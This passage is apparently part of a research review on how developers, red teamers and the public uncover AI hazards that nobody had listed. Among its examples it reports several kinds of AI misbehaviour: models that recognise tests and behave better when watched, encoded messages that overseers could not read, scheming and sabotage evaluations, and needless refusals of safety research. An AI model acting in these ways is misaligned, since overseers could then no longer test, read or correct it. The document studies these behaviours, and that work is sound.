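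The grid of 30 combinations also shows what the organisers left out. They chose no scenario in which AI falls short of superintelligence and is also hard to control, because they thought control was more feasible for less capable systems. Their second scenario mentions accidents with unreliable AI agents, but it assumes that control has improved greatly. Someone looking for unlisted hazards could start with the combinations that no scenario covers.

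### Adding a language model to the team

A language model might make up for some of the weaknesses of a group, whose members have to wait their turn to speak and may worry about their reputations. Govers and colleagues tested this in ten workshops with 54 people. Participants imagined working for the company making a product and listed the product's benefits, its risks and ways to address them. Half the teams had an AI tool built on GPT-4.1, a leading model of early 2025.

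The researchers had developed the tool in earlier workshops. Its first version suggested an idea unprompted every few minutes, which participants found intrusive and one called "patronising". The final version responded only when asked. It could give a hint of three to five words about a neglected area, suggest a risk, group similar notes, or look up real incidents.

The ten workshops produced these numbers of ideas:

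| | Chatbot, no AI help | Chatbot, AI help | Kidney system, no AI help | Kidney system, AI help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 29 | 68 | 27 | 33 |
| Risks | 80 | 96 | 42 | 46 |
| Remedies | 54 | 78 | 29 | 59 |
| Total | 163 | 242 | 98 | 138 |

Teams with AI help produced 48% more ideas about the chatbot. For the kidney system, the increase was 41% based on the totals, although Govers and colleagues report 22% in their text. Most of the extra ideas were benefits and remedies. The number of risks rose by only 20% for the chatbot and 10% for the kidney system.

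Five raters, recruited online from people who worked in law or AI engineering and used AI regularly, scored each idea. They rated the chatbot risks from AI-assisted teams as more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 out of 5), more probable and more severe, but hardly more novel (1.83 against 1.80 out of 3). For the kidney system, the risks were no more plausible, probable or severe with AI help, though they were more specific to the product, and the remedies seemed somewhat more effective.

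Govers and colleagues suggest that the tool helped less with kidneys because a team needs enough expertise to build on a model's suggestions. Their demographic table supports this, because it lists nobody from health or life sciences in the two kidney teams that had the tool. A transplant surgeon might have turned a vague hint about fairness into a specific worry about patients who live far from a hospital. We can infer little from this result about how much AI would help a team of specialists.

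The study also had few teams, despite its 54 participants. Only one team worked under each combination of product, method and AI help, so the chatbot comparison is between three teams with AI help and three without, and the kidney comparison is between two with and two without. One unusually inventive person could have affected dozens of ideas. The statistical tests compare individual ideas, and Govers and colleagues don't report adjusting for ideas from the same team being related.

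Fewer than a quarter of the ideas came directly from the tool. Teams used it mainly when they had run out of ideas or time, and one participant observed that people under time pressure became less critical of its suggestions. The researchers noticed that the risks the tool suggested were mostly about what the model could do, while people thought more about society and the long term. If outsiders are most useful for finding harms that arise from how people use a product, the tool gave them the least help with that task.

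After working on the chatbot with AI help, participants reported less anxiety about it (1.77 against 2.47 out of 5), more confidence in assessing its risks, and more willingness to recommend it to a friend or relative. They may have felt better because they had thought of remedies. But the fault-tree experiments showed how easily a list with gaps looks complete, and a longer list may look even more so. A company therefore couldn't tell from these ratings alone whether the product had become safer.

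### Simulating the people who weren't invited

An internal team could also ask a language model to play people who aren't in the room. Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia built such a system and tested it on a companion chatbot (*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, 2026).

The system starts with five roles: developer, designer, decision-maker, user and regulator. A language model plays each role and names other people who influence the chatbot or are affected by it. Those simulated people name others, until nobody new comes up or the process reaches a set limit. The program then links these stakeholders in a network, and each one proposes risks after seeing those proposed by the stakeholders linked to it. The most successful design is a "small-world" network, in which most links are within close groups and a few are between groups.

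The last step is to rank the risks. One ranking uses betweenness centrality, a measure of how often a stakeholder lies on the shortest path between two others. A simulated parent, for instance, may connect a group concerned with family life to a group concerned with technology. If *C(s)* is the betweenness of stakeholder *s*, the score of a risk *r* is

score(r) = sum of C(s) over all stakeholders s who raised r

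A risk that only the parent raised can therefore rank above one that several less connected stakeholders raised. This is quite different from a consensus rule, but it favors ideas from well-connected people rather than ideas of higher quality.

Zhou and colleagues compared versions of the system on two scores out of 5, one for novelty and one combining qualities such as plausibility and severity. All the network versions in this table use the small-world design and rank risks by betweenness.

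| Version | Combined score | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| One model answering one prompt | 3.29 | 2.32 |
| Several simulated stakeholders without the network design | 3.72 | 2.98 |
| Network, five fixed roles | 3.19 | 2.36 |
| Network, 30 fixed roles | 3.73 | 3.12 |
| Network, five roles plus those the model added | 3.99 | 3.48 |

The choice of stakeholders seems to have mattered more than the network, which Zhou and colleagues emphasise. With five fixed roles, the network scored about the same for novelty as a single prompt. When the model could add roles, the novelty score rose by 1.12 points. Replacing the small-world network with a random one then lowered it by only 0.26. An internal team could skip the simulation, ask a model who else the product affects, and telephone some of those people. Zhou and colleagues recommend using the simulation to decide whom to recruit, and warn against presenting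 its output to regulators as testimony from real people.

### What the novelty scores measured

A novelty score of 3.48 out of 5 is not evidence that the system finds unlisted hazards, because of how Zhou and colleagues calculated the scores.

The researchers started with 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had named in earlier workshops, and had five raters score them. The raters scored novelty on a scale from mundane to imaginative. They weren't asked to check whether anyone had already published the risk or whether a developer already had it on a list. The researchers then looked for risks from the various systems that matched the practitioners' risks, and based the evaluation on those matches.

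Of the 244 risks the practitioners named, 108 (44%) matched something that at least one system had produced. The systems together missed the other 136, unless the matching overlooked some equivalents. If a system produced a risk that no practitioner had named, that risk had no match and received no score, so the evaluation left out the risks that might have been new. A high novelty score shows that a system reproduced the practitioners' more imaginative ideas, which is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the system found risks they had missed.

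In the highest-scoring example, the simulated parent warned of "developing an unhealthy over-reliance on the chatbot", to the detriment of a child's social life. The warning received 5 out of 5 for novelty, but Zhou and colleagues concede that earlier literature had already documented the harm. The practitioners' own list includes social alienation caused by overreliance on a chatbot, and overreliance was also on the list that Saeri and colleagues gave their Delphi panel.

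Zhou and colleagues say that the practitioners' list came from eight workshops in the dataset of Govers and colleagues, all starting from a blank slate, but Govers and colleagues held only five chatbot workshops without an AI tool. Some of the "human" risks may therefore have come from a language model, which would make the comparison between people and machines less clear. The practitioners also weren't the internal team of a real chatbot company, so a developer's list might have included even a risk that they all missed.

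To test for unlisted hazards, the researchers would need to examine the unmatched risks. They could remove the duplicates and the implausible ones, search the literature for the rest, and ask a chatbot company which of those were already on its list on a given date. That would take more work than scoring the matches, but the number left would indicate how many plausible, unlisted hazards had been found.

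### Giving a team the machine's list

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether risks listed by simulated stakeholders are a good starting point for people. They recruited 40 young chatbot users, mostly from non-Western backgrounds, and divided them into 11 teams of three or four. Five teams read a list of risks from the practitioners, and the other six read an equally long list from the simulated stakeholders. Every team then made a futures wheel.

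| Average number of risks per team | Practitioners' list | Simulated stakeholders' list |
|---|---|---|
| First ring | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Second ring | 5.2 | 8.7 |
| Third ring | 5.2 | 7.2 |
| Total | 15.6 | 21.1 |

The teams with the simulated stakeholders' list found 35% more risks than the teams with the practitioners' list, and all of the increase was in the outer rings. They named more social, economic and environmental harms (5.6 against 2.4 per team) and more failures of the AI system (3.5 against none). The teams with the practitioners' list named slightly more risks to privacy and security.

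This result is promising, and random assignment makes it better evidence than most in this field. But the difference is only about 33 risks across six teams, so one or two teams that listed unusually many risks could account for much of it. Zhou and colleagues report no significance test and no figures for individual teams. An exact test would have been easy, because there are only 462 ways to divide 11 teams into groups of five and six, and one can count how many give a difference at least as large as the one observed.

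The two lists also differed in style. The practitioners' list has short, general entries such as "Possibilities of scams" and "Difficulties in legislating effectively". The simulated stakeholders' list has longer, more specific ones, such as "Users could misunderstand medication advice and take medicine incorrectly." The consequences of taking medicine incorrectly are much easier to describe than those of difficulties in legislating. The gap might have shrunk if an editor had rewritten the practitioners' risks as complete sentences about particular people.

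Every team started with a list, so the experiment can't show whether either list was better than none. The researchers also didn't rate the teams' risks for plausibility or check them for novelty. More entries in the outer rings are only partly a benefit if they are less plausible and no more original, as such entries were in the study by Govers and colleagues.

As on a Delphi panel, people should write down their own ideas before they see such a list. Govers and colleagues quote two participants who wanted to come up with their own ideas before using AI.

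### Eight thousand scenarios

Language models can also generate far more scenarios than a workshop could. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents in the workplace, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. They took 2,078 tasks from a US government database of occupations and asked gpt-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, for up to five ways an agent could cause harm when doing or assisting with each task. This produced 8,356 scenarios, about four per task.

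The researchers then tried to fit every scenario into an existing classification of risks from generative AI. They set aside those that didn't fit, looked for recurring themes among them, and added new categories or subcategories where needed. They also included 222 real incidents and 11 failures from a study of agents' behaviour. The final classification has 15 categories.

This is a more useful test than a novelty score, because it compares the output with a particular list to find what is missing. But people may already know about a hazard that a classification leaves out. La Malfa and colleagues compared their categories with ten other classifications of AI risk and found that none of the ten fully covered operational failures, such as a system going down, which every company that runs a computer system knows about.

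The second-largest category, with 21% of the scenarios, is the erosion of workers' abilities. In most of these scenarios, people who work alongside an agent gradually stop questioning or checking what it produces. This harm is unlikely to appear in an incident database because it doesn't happen on a particular day, so a method that doesn't depend on incidents is valuable here. The idea is old, however, and La Malfa and colleagues trace it to a warning in a 1983 paper on automation, that people lose skills they no longer practise. The 21% is also only a share of the scenarios the model wrote and doesn't measure how often the problem occurs at work.

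Forty-five workers from ten occupations rated a sample of the scenarios, ten for each occupation. They gave the scenarios 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility and 2.96 for originality. A second language model, which rated the whole collection, gave 4.81 for plausibility but only 1.80 for originality. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the originality score was low because the model's training data contained similar ideas. If so, scenarios that are new to a particular nurse or accountant may already be well known elsewhere. They would still be useful to an internal team that had never thought about nursing or accountancy.

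The prompt probably made the scenarios more conventional. The researchers limited the model to five scenarios per task partly to avoid highly speculative cases, which is reasonable when building a classification but not when looking for hazards nobody has thought of. They also used a model far less capable than current ones, so the ratings are weak evidence of what a model could suggest today.

The clearest omission from the scenarios was geopolitical and security risks. None of the 8,356 scenarios belonged to this category, which is one of the 15 only because La Malfa and colleagues added real incidents. Asking for thousands more scenarios would probably not have helped, because each began with one worker's task, and few such tasks would lead a model to write about a hostile state.

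## What have outside specialists found when they tested models before release?

External red teamers can try out a product, while people in a scenario workshop have to imagine what it will do. The red teamers may therefore run into behaviour that nobody imagined, and they can show the developer a transcript or recording of it.

OpenAI has invited outsiders to test its models since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022. Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) give four reasons for this in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. The company wants to find new risks, test its safeguards, draw on specialist knowledge, and have independent people contribute to its assessments. Testers can do most of this without finding a hazard that OpenAI hadn't thought of, so it takes some care to work out which of their discoveries were new.

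### How OpenAI sets up the tests

OpenAI starts by deciding which fields to test and whom to recruit. For GPT-4, it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act autonomously and seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and bias in how the model depicted people. Ideally, each field comes with starting questions about who might harm whom, and how.

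The company then chooses which version of the model the testers will use:

| Version | What testers can learn | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased, without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing restrains it | It is awkward to use and unlike the product that people will get |
| Unreleased, with some safeguards | Whether the model itself refuses harmful requests | It still differs from the product |
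| Unreleased, with safeguards in the model and the surrounding system | Whether the wider system blocks what the model lets through | It may lack the live service's monitoring and enforcement |
| Released product | How everything works together | The public is already using it |

Ahmad and colleagues recommend the earliest versions for an open-ended search for new risks, but warn that later changes may make the results obsolete.

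Testers can often try whatever they like in an exploratory campaign, but in a more structured one OpenAI tells them which fields to cover, which threats to consider and how to present their results. What they can test also depends on the interface. A tester with programming access can send prompts automatically, while one who uses the finished app sees what a customer would see.

Testers usually record each prompt and response, the type of problem, how serious they think it is and why. OpenAI's staff then work out whether an existing policy covers each example. If none does, they must decide whether to write a new policy or change how they want the model to behave.

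This would be a convenient point to look for unlisted hazards. A developer could count the findings that no policy covered and publish the number along with the date of the policies. OpenAI also turns some findings into automated tests by having a language model write more prompts like the testers'. Later models can then be routinely checked for a hazard that one person happened to notice.

### Who decides where to look

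OpenAI's internal teams generally make the first choice of fields because they know how the company built the model and have seen the early test results. This is sensible, but their list may have gaps, and the same teams decide which outsiders to ask.

Ahmad and colleagues' sample list of fields includes medicine, with questions about whether the model has become overconfident or invents citations. A doctor could answer both questions without considering that patients at home might use a chatbot to adjust their insulin doses, as in the earlier example. The doctor could still raise the problem, since Ahmad and colleagues want testers to help shape the questions and broaden the fields. But a prison officer or a debt adviser wouldn't have that chance if the company hadn't thought of prisons or debt.

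Open invitations help a little. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI asked safety and security researchers to apply to test its next models, which lets in people it doesn't know, though only from within the field. According to OpenAI, its bug bounty programme also accepts reports of potentially harmful actions by its agents that the programme doesn't list, provided the harm is plausible and material.

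### GPT-4o's imitation of users' voices

In testing, GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can hold a spoken conversation, occasionally began to speak in a voice like the user's. In one recording, it shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice resembling the red teamer's. Ahmad and colleagues use this as their example of a new risk found through red teaming.

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), which describes the model's risks and safeguards, is less definite about who discovered the behaviour. It says only that "we also observed" it during testing. The caption to the recording shows that a red teamer encountered it, but an employee could have noticed it earlier.

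More than 100 outsiders from 29 countries, speaking 45 languages, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. In the first phase, ten people tried an early version, one exchange at a time. By the last phase, 65 people were talking to a near-final version in real time through a phone app. In testing, the model occasionally imitated a user's voice, and OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages, which users produce when they cough or are somewhere noisy, such as a car. If that is typical, testers with varied voices and surroundings may have been more useful than testers with specialist knowledge.

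OpenAI staff knew that people might use such a model to impersonate someone. In late 2022 they had developed Voice Engine, which can copy a voice from a 15-second sample. When they used it to give ChatGPT a voice in September 2023, they limited it to the voices of professional actors because of the risks. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), dated 7 June, named voice generation as a source of new risks from GPT-4o and said the company would allow only preset voices.

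None of this shows that staff expected the model to imitate people without being asked. The June post is inconclusive because outsiders had been testing for about three months by then and may already have reported the problem.

Whether the unprompted voice imitations were an unlisted hazard depends on whether the entry OpenAI already had would have led it to deal with them. If OpenAI had thought only of deliberate impersonation, it might have just stopped users from uploading voice samples, and the unprompted imitations would have continued.

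The safeguards OpenAI adopted cover both. It trained the model to use the approved voices and added a separate program that monitors the output and cuts it off if the voice doesn't match. In internal tests, this program caught every meaningful deviation, although about 4% of its alarms in English were false. The June post mentions that OpenAI was developing new classifiers, but not what they were for. The imitation is probably best described as a new route to a harm already on the list.

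The evidence that outsiders found it is OpenAI's own statement, but this is relatively good evidence because OpenAI describes the behaviour, the period of testing and the resulting change, and has published a recording. A copy of its internal list from before March 2024 would make the case much stronger. Even then, staff might soon have found the problem themselves, since coughs and car noise are common.

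### Other discoveries in the same campaigns

Red teamers also discovered that GPT-4 could read and write text in codes such as Base64, which turns ordinary writing into a string of letters, digits and symbols. According to Ahmad and colleagues, this led OpenAI to study whether the model could encrypt or compress a message that another model could then decode. AI systems would be harder to supervise if they could exchange messages that people can't easily read. This finding may be a better example of an unlisted hazard than the voice imitation, because it prompted a new line of testing. But showing that nobody at OpenAI had thought of the hazard would again require a dated list.

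In the PDF edition of the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI credits red teamers with several smaller findings. They noticed that the model sometimes spoke other languages with a non-native accent. They also worried that false information might be more persuasive when the model said it aloud, especially with emotion.

OpenAI did test how persuasive the model's voice was, in a study of political opinions with more than 3,800 people in the United States. Recordings of the model changed opinions 78% as much as recordings of people did, and conversations with it 65% as much as conversations with people. This suggests that the model's voice was not unusually persuasive. The study doesn't fully address the red teamers' concern, which was whether the model's falsehoods are more persuasive in speech than in text.

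During early testing, some people spoke to GPT-4o as if they had formed a bond with it. One said, "This is our last day together." OpenAI says this observation came from both red teaming and internal testing, so outside testers deserve only part of the credit. The hazard was already known from an earlier study of people's relationships with the companion chatbot Replika, which OpenAI cites. OpenAI said these instances appeared benign and that it would study emotional reliance further.

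### New hazards and gaps in safeguards

Developers report gaps in their safeguards far more often than new hazards. Someone who gets a model to produce what it is supposed to refuse has found such a gap, but the developer must already have known about the hazard to have built a safeguard against it. In 2025, for example, specialists from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, looked for security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks on a user's behalf, and OpenAI worked with them to fix what they found. Meta wrote in its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, that an outside team found a handful of ways past the new model's safeguards and that the company closed most of them before launch.

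These discoveries are valuable, but a company could close many such gaps without adding anything to its list of hazards. They are also easier to report than new hazards, because a transcript can prove that the model broke an existing rule. A tester who has found a new hazard must first persuade the company that the behaviour is harmful. For example, some people would call GPT-4o's poor accent a form of bias, while others would call it a minor fault in the product.

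### What outsiders reported in 2025 and 2026

Several specialist organisations now assess models before release, usually for a hazard they already have in mind. Apollo Research, which tests for deception and related behaviour, reported in 2026 that it had found no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in the models it used for comparison. Scheming means that an AI system evades oversight to pursue a goal. Such a result helps estimate a known risk but doesn't identify a new one.

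Outside evaluators can test for a hazard that the developer's framework doesn't name. When Apollo tested GPT-4o for scheming in 2024, after the text version had come out, OpenAI's framework tracked only cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". Model autonomy covered some related abilities, such as whether a model could copy itself out of the company's control. Apollo's scenarios tested whether the model would follow its developers' wishes only while under oversight, and it did this poorly. Apollo widened the range of hazards tested for, but OpenAI already knew about this one, since it had arranged the assessment.

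Biologists took a more active part in 2025. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company asked specialists to devise their own scenarios for biological misuse and work through them with versions of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 that answered every request. The specialists scored how much the models would help an expert like themselves, compared with a novice. Biological misuse was already on OpenAI's list of hazards, and the results became part of the assessment before each launch. The specialists may have found new routes to misuse, but a responsible company wouldn't publish them.

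To see what a malicious user might achieve with gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's staff trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it. OpenAI asked outsiders to review its methods instead of testing the model themselves. It changed the process in response to their criticisms, and published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. A similar record for hazards that outsiders name would answer many of the questions raised here.

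Outsiders can also examine a developer's reasoning without its help. Barrett (2026) and co-authors had only limited contact with Google DeepMind when they reviewed its published argument that one of its models was incapable of scheming, and they identified what they considered important weaknesses. They were looking for gaps in the reasoning about an already named hazard, so they didn't find a new one either.

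The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether Anthropic's models would sabotage AI safety research. Neither Mythos Preview nor Claude Opus 4.7, both from 2026, tried to do so spontaneously. The institute also noted that both refused to help with safety research much less often than earlier models had. Such refusals aren't sabotage, but they could delay safety work, and an evaluator looking only for sabotage might not have recorded them. Developers had long measured needless refusals in general, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o, so refusals to help with safety research look like a new example of a known problem. The drop in refusals doesn't by itself show that Anthropic acted on the institute's findings.

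When Apollo assessed Muse Spark, it found the highest rate it had ever seen of "evaluation awareness", a model's tendency to recognise that it is being tested. Meta then searched the model's written reasoning on ten sets of tests. It found signs of suspicion in an average of 17.6% of responses on public tests, but only 1.0% on Meta's own unpublished tests.

In three of the ten sets, the model performed significantly better when it had mentioned a test. (Meta's summary gives the total as 20 sets.) For example, when researchers asked about an image that wasn't there, the model made something up in 14% of the responses that mentioned a test and 32% of the others. Meta cautions that other differences between the responses could explain this. It found no sign that the problem affected its tests of dangerous capabilities, and released the model.

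Evaluation awareness was already a recognised hazard, and Meta had its own measure of it. Apollo added a comparison with other companies' models, which an outside evaluator is well placed to make.

One hazard came from the testing itself and was discovered by accident. Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, was running hacking exercises that it meant to keep offline. According to OpenAI, a configuration mistake gave the models access to the public internet. OpenAI responded with plans to make outside testing more secure.

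These examples come mostly from OpenAI and its partners, so they are weak evidence of how often outsiders find something new. Finding out would require going through every developer's system cards and every evaluator's reports. None of the examples clearly shows an outsider identifying a hazard that the developer had missed, though the encoded messages and the voice imitation come closest.

### Limits on outside testers, and the reasons for them

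Testers may have to work quickly, on a model that is still changing. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, an online post, quotes the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in 2026. Apollo received an early version on 24 January and another on 26 January. Behaviour it had noticed in the first version might have disappeared by the second, and new behaviour might have appeared. Some evaluators now have longer placements inside companies, which may ease this problem.

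Developers have practical reasons for restricting access. An unfinished model needs extra engineering before outsiders can use it, and a leak could be dangerous if the model has no safeguards. Ahmad and colleagues add that early access may give testers an unfair advantage in their own research or business. They also note that red teaming is expensive and that reading harmful material for days can distress testers.

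Outside assessors of OpenAI's models sign confidentiality agreements, and the company must approve their work before they publish it. OpenAI says that this review protects confidential information and ensures accuracy, and that it tries to make publication possible. Several organisations have published assessments after review, including METR, which measures what AI systems can do autonomously. OpenAI offers to pay its assessors, though some decline, and says that payment never depends on the results.

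The contract excerpts that OpenAI has published treat the output of unreleased models as confidential, including output from versions that the company never releases. If a tester finds a hazard in an early version and the company removes it before launch, the tester can describe that success publicly only with OpenAI's permission. The public record therefore probably understates what outsiders find, although nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

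The results also depend on who takes part. A different hundred people might not have coughed at the right moment, and a team without a chemist might not recognise a dangerous answer about chemistry. Ahmad and colleagues expect this problem to grow as models improve, because testers will need more expertise to judge the answers. A developer could measure the effect by recruiting two teams separately and comparing their findings, as capture-recapture compares two lists.

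### Why finding nothing does not show that nothing is there

Suppose a model misbehaves with probability *p* in each conversation, and testers hold *n* independent conversations with it. The chance that they never see the behaviour is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If a behaviour occurs in a fraction *p* of conversations, the chance of seeing no cases in *n* conversations is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. Testers who find nothing in 10,000 conversations can therefore be fairly confident that the behaviour occurs in fewer than 3 conversations in 10,000. If the public then has ten million conversations a day, there could still be up to 3,000 cases a day.

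Even this assumes that the tests resemble ordinary use. Testers who pretend to be ill for an afternoon don't have to decide whether to take their medication. They also don't use the chatbot for long enough to come to depend on it, and a hazard that takes months to develop won't appear in short conversations, however many they have.

It also assumes that the model behaves the same way whether or not somebody is testing it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real conversations, but detects 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will then misbehave in 0.1% of tests. After 1,000 tests, there is a 37% chance that testers will have seen no misbehaviour. If the model couldn't detect tests, that chance would be about 0.004%.

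There is good evidence that models can recognise tests. UK AISI found that all the models it examined could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked to. Bengio and colleagues warn in the 2026 safety report that, because of this, dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. Researchers at OpenAI write that such awareness has already affected the results of alignment tests. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025), a talk by a researcher at Apollo, describes experiments that directly changed a model's awareness of being tested. Covert harmful behaviour became more common when the researchers removed this awareness and less common when they added it.

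Evaluators detect a model's awareness of being tested mainly by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, and developers decide whether evaluators can see that reasoning. Apollo Research (2026) expects more capable models to be better at hiding their suspicions, so even evaluators who can read the reasoning may miss them. In *Evaluation Awareness*, O'Brien recommends that policymakers set standard terms of access for outside evaluators and make sure models' reasoning remains readable.

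When a hazard is known, a developer can allow for this uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Meta did much the same with Muse Spark. But if neither the staff nor the testers have thought of a hazard, clean results give the company no reason to add a safeguard against it.

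## What have civil society and affected people noticed that developers had not?

Some people have depended on a chatbot for a year, and charities, trade unions and patients' groups hear from many of them. Consulting these people and groups should therefore reveal hazards that a developer's staff and invited testers miss.

There is only modest evidence that civil society and affected people have noticed harms that developers had not. When researchers compared the harms named by lay people with lists by experts, each group included some that the other lacked or rarely mentioned. But most of the lay people's additions described in more detail a harm that experts already knew about. The expert lists came from published research, so the comparisons can't show what any developer's internal team had overlooked.

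Lay people and affected people are different but overlapping groups. A lay person has no specialist knowledge of AI. An affected person is someone whose life an AI system changes, such as an applicant whose CV it rejects or a nurse whose shifts it plans. A sample of the general public may include nobody harmed by a particular product.

### What the participants do

In a public workshop, people learn about a technology, try it and discuss what it could lead to. The largest series covered here is the Global AI Dialogues. *Anticipating Risks and Identifying Governance Measures* (Ullstein, Hohendanner and Grossklags, 2025) reports that 284 people took part in Germany, Nigeria, Japan, India, Mexico and Bolivia in the second half of 2024. Some discussed generative AI, and others discussed facial recognition and similar technologies.

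*Initiating the Global AI Dialogues* (Hohendanner, Ullstein and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure for generative AI. Participants received reading material in advance and heard short talks on the day. In groups of four to seven, they used AI to make a greeting card, read summaries of recent news stories and chose a question, such as what would happen if every pupil had an AI learning companion. They then drew a version of the futures wheel with up to four rings. When they began to run out of ideas, a facilitator handed out cards describing four types of risk from the academic literature.

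Each person had three or four votes for the consequences most worth discussing. Any consequence with at least one vote went through to the next stage, so the majority couldn't discard an idea that one member cared about, as a majority can on a Delphi panel. The members judged how likely and serious these consequences were, named who might benefit or suffer, then described a future they wanted and worked backwards to the measures it would require.

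The order of activities in a workshop affects what people say. *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world* (2025) describes five-hour workshops in Argentina and Peru, with separate sessions for lay people and professionals. Participants spent the first half discussing their healthcare system and their experiences of it, before the researchers introduced chatbots. Someone who has just described waiting months for an appointment may think of different dangers from someone who has just read a list of AI risks.

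People write scenarios alone, so nobody has to wait for a turn to speak. In *Anticipating Impacts* (Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger, 2023), 156 people living in the EU each wrote a story of about 300 words on how generative AI might damage the news in five years' time. Each story needed a setting, characters and a plot, which forces the writer to explain how the harm comes about. In *My Future with My Chatbot* (2024), 106 Americans did something similar for personal chatbots. The method is also cheap: paying the writers in the news study £11 each cost about £1,700, not counting the researchers' time.

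In a user audit, ordinary people test a system already in use, perhaps with their own names, dialects or medical conditions, and report whatever seems harmful. This is like red teaming, except that the testers need no specialist training. An audit can provide better evidence than a story because the developer can repeat the test. Zhou and colleagues count such audits among the methods that bring out people's values and experience, but consider these methods expensive and hard to scale.

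A standing council brings the same advocates or clinicians together repeatedly to advise a company. Its members have time to learn how the products work, and at each meeting they can ask what happened to their earlier advice. But the company may set the agenda, and people who advise it for years may start to share its views.

Some forms of consultation give people no way to raise new hazards. *Building Socio-culturally Inclusive Stereotype Resources with Community Engagement* (2023) points out that people who are asked only to label statements can confirm or reject them but can't give their own view of the subject. It suggests workshops and focus groups to identify specific types of harm, and surveys to hear from more people.

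### What people said in Nigeria, Japan and Germany

Hohendanner and colleagues report results from 76 people in 14 groups across three countries. Groups in all three worried about who would be left out. Nigerian groups named people without internet access and retired people who don't use AI but could still suffer if others misinterpret its answers. One Nigerian group listed booksellers among those who might lose out.

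Four of the five German groups called for safe and robust systems, compared with one of five in Nigeria and one of four in Japan. All five Nigerian groups wanted to encourage people to use AI, partly to make up for a lack of resources. An internal team that lists only the dangers of using its product might not consider what happens to people who can't get it.

However, unequal access was already on expert lists. A well-known catalogue of risks from language models, which Kieslich and colleagues summarise in their 2023 study, has a category for "automation, access, and environmental harms". The example of the Nigerian bookseller describes one such harm in more detail. It could still be useful, because "automation" probably wouldn't prompt a developer to ask how free AI summaries affect a shop that sells textbooks.

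Ullstein and colleagues sorted participants' main concerns about facial processing into five groups: misuse and weak governance, inaccurate results, loss of rights and changes in behaviour, economic risks, and environmental risks. These are all familiar too, but the sorting may hide some new ones, since an unusual worry about a particular market or police station ends up under "misuse".

These dialogues are weak evidence about unlisted hazards in any case. Hohendanner and colleagues wanted to know what role people thought AI should play in a desirable future, not to find hazards missing from a list. The participants had also read news summaries and risk cards, which may have given them some of their concerns. If the facilitators had switched to a different colour of sticky note after handing out the cards, the notes would show which ideas participants wrote down before seeing them.

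### How Americans' worries differed from an expert list

Mun, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Particip-AI*, made a more direct comparison. In a survey that took about 25 minutes, they asked 295 people in the United States about AI like the chatbots of the time and about a much more capable system five to ten years away. Each person chose the task that AI would change most, then described the harm if somebody misused AI for that task, if AI did the task badly, and if nobody ever developed AI for it. The survey is too old to show what people think about AI now, but the comparison is still informative.

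Mun and colleagues compared the answers with a 2023 expert taxonomy by Solaiman and colleagues and found "additional or more detailed" harms, including distrust of AI, distrust of institutions, and stalled progress. About 6% of participants mentioned distrust of institutions when asked about misuse, and about 5% when asked about poor performance. One participant feared that people would lose trust in medical professionals, which could happen if an AI system gave patients bad advice.

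This was probably not a new kind of harm. According to Kieslich and colleagues, the expert taxonomy already had a category for trustworthiness and autonomy. The taxonomy also came from workshops that included people from civil society, so it wasn't purely a specialists' list. The lay participants added a detail by identifying whose reputation might suffer. A hospital could act on that, for example by asking patients whether a chatbot's mistake has changed how they feel about their doctor.

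Lay people mentioned environmental damage and the treatment of workers who prepare data for AI less often than experts did. When asked what good might come of not developing AI for their chosen task, only two of the 295 participants mentioned an environmental benefit, such as saving energy. This makes sense because most users never see a data centre or meet the people who label training data.

When participants were asked about not developing AI, they gave answers that a list of dangers would normally leave out. They wrote that immigrants would find it harder to get translations and that lonely people would lose a chance of company. A developer could ask the same question before withdrawing a product that people rely on.

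Mun and colleagues' analysis could hide rare harms. Three researchers built a set of categories from about 80 people's answers, and GPT-4 sorted most of the rest into them. GPT-4 agreed reasonably well with the researchers, and this is a sensible way to count common concerns. But a harm that only one person named would probably end up under a broad heading or "other". Mun and colleagues published all the answers, so a developer could read them alongside its own list.

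### Stories by readers, writers and technology workers

Kieslich and colleagues collected their stories about the news in August and September 2023, so these are also dated. They removed 20 off-topic stories and 17 that seemed to come from a chatbot, which left 119. The writers were news consumers, content creators such as journalists and copywriters, and people who worked in information technology.

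The table shows which groups mentioned some of the harms:

| Harm | News consumers (35) | Content creators (41) | Technology workers (43) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fake news | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Addiction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mental harm | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of revenue | Yes | Yes | No |
| Loss of control over AI | No | No | Yes |
| Environmental costs | No | No | No |

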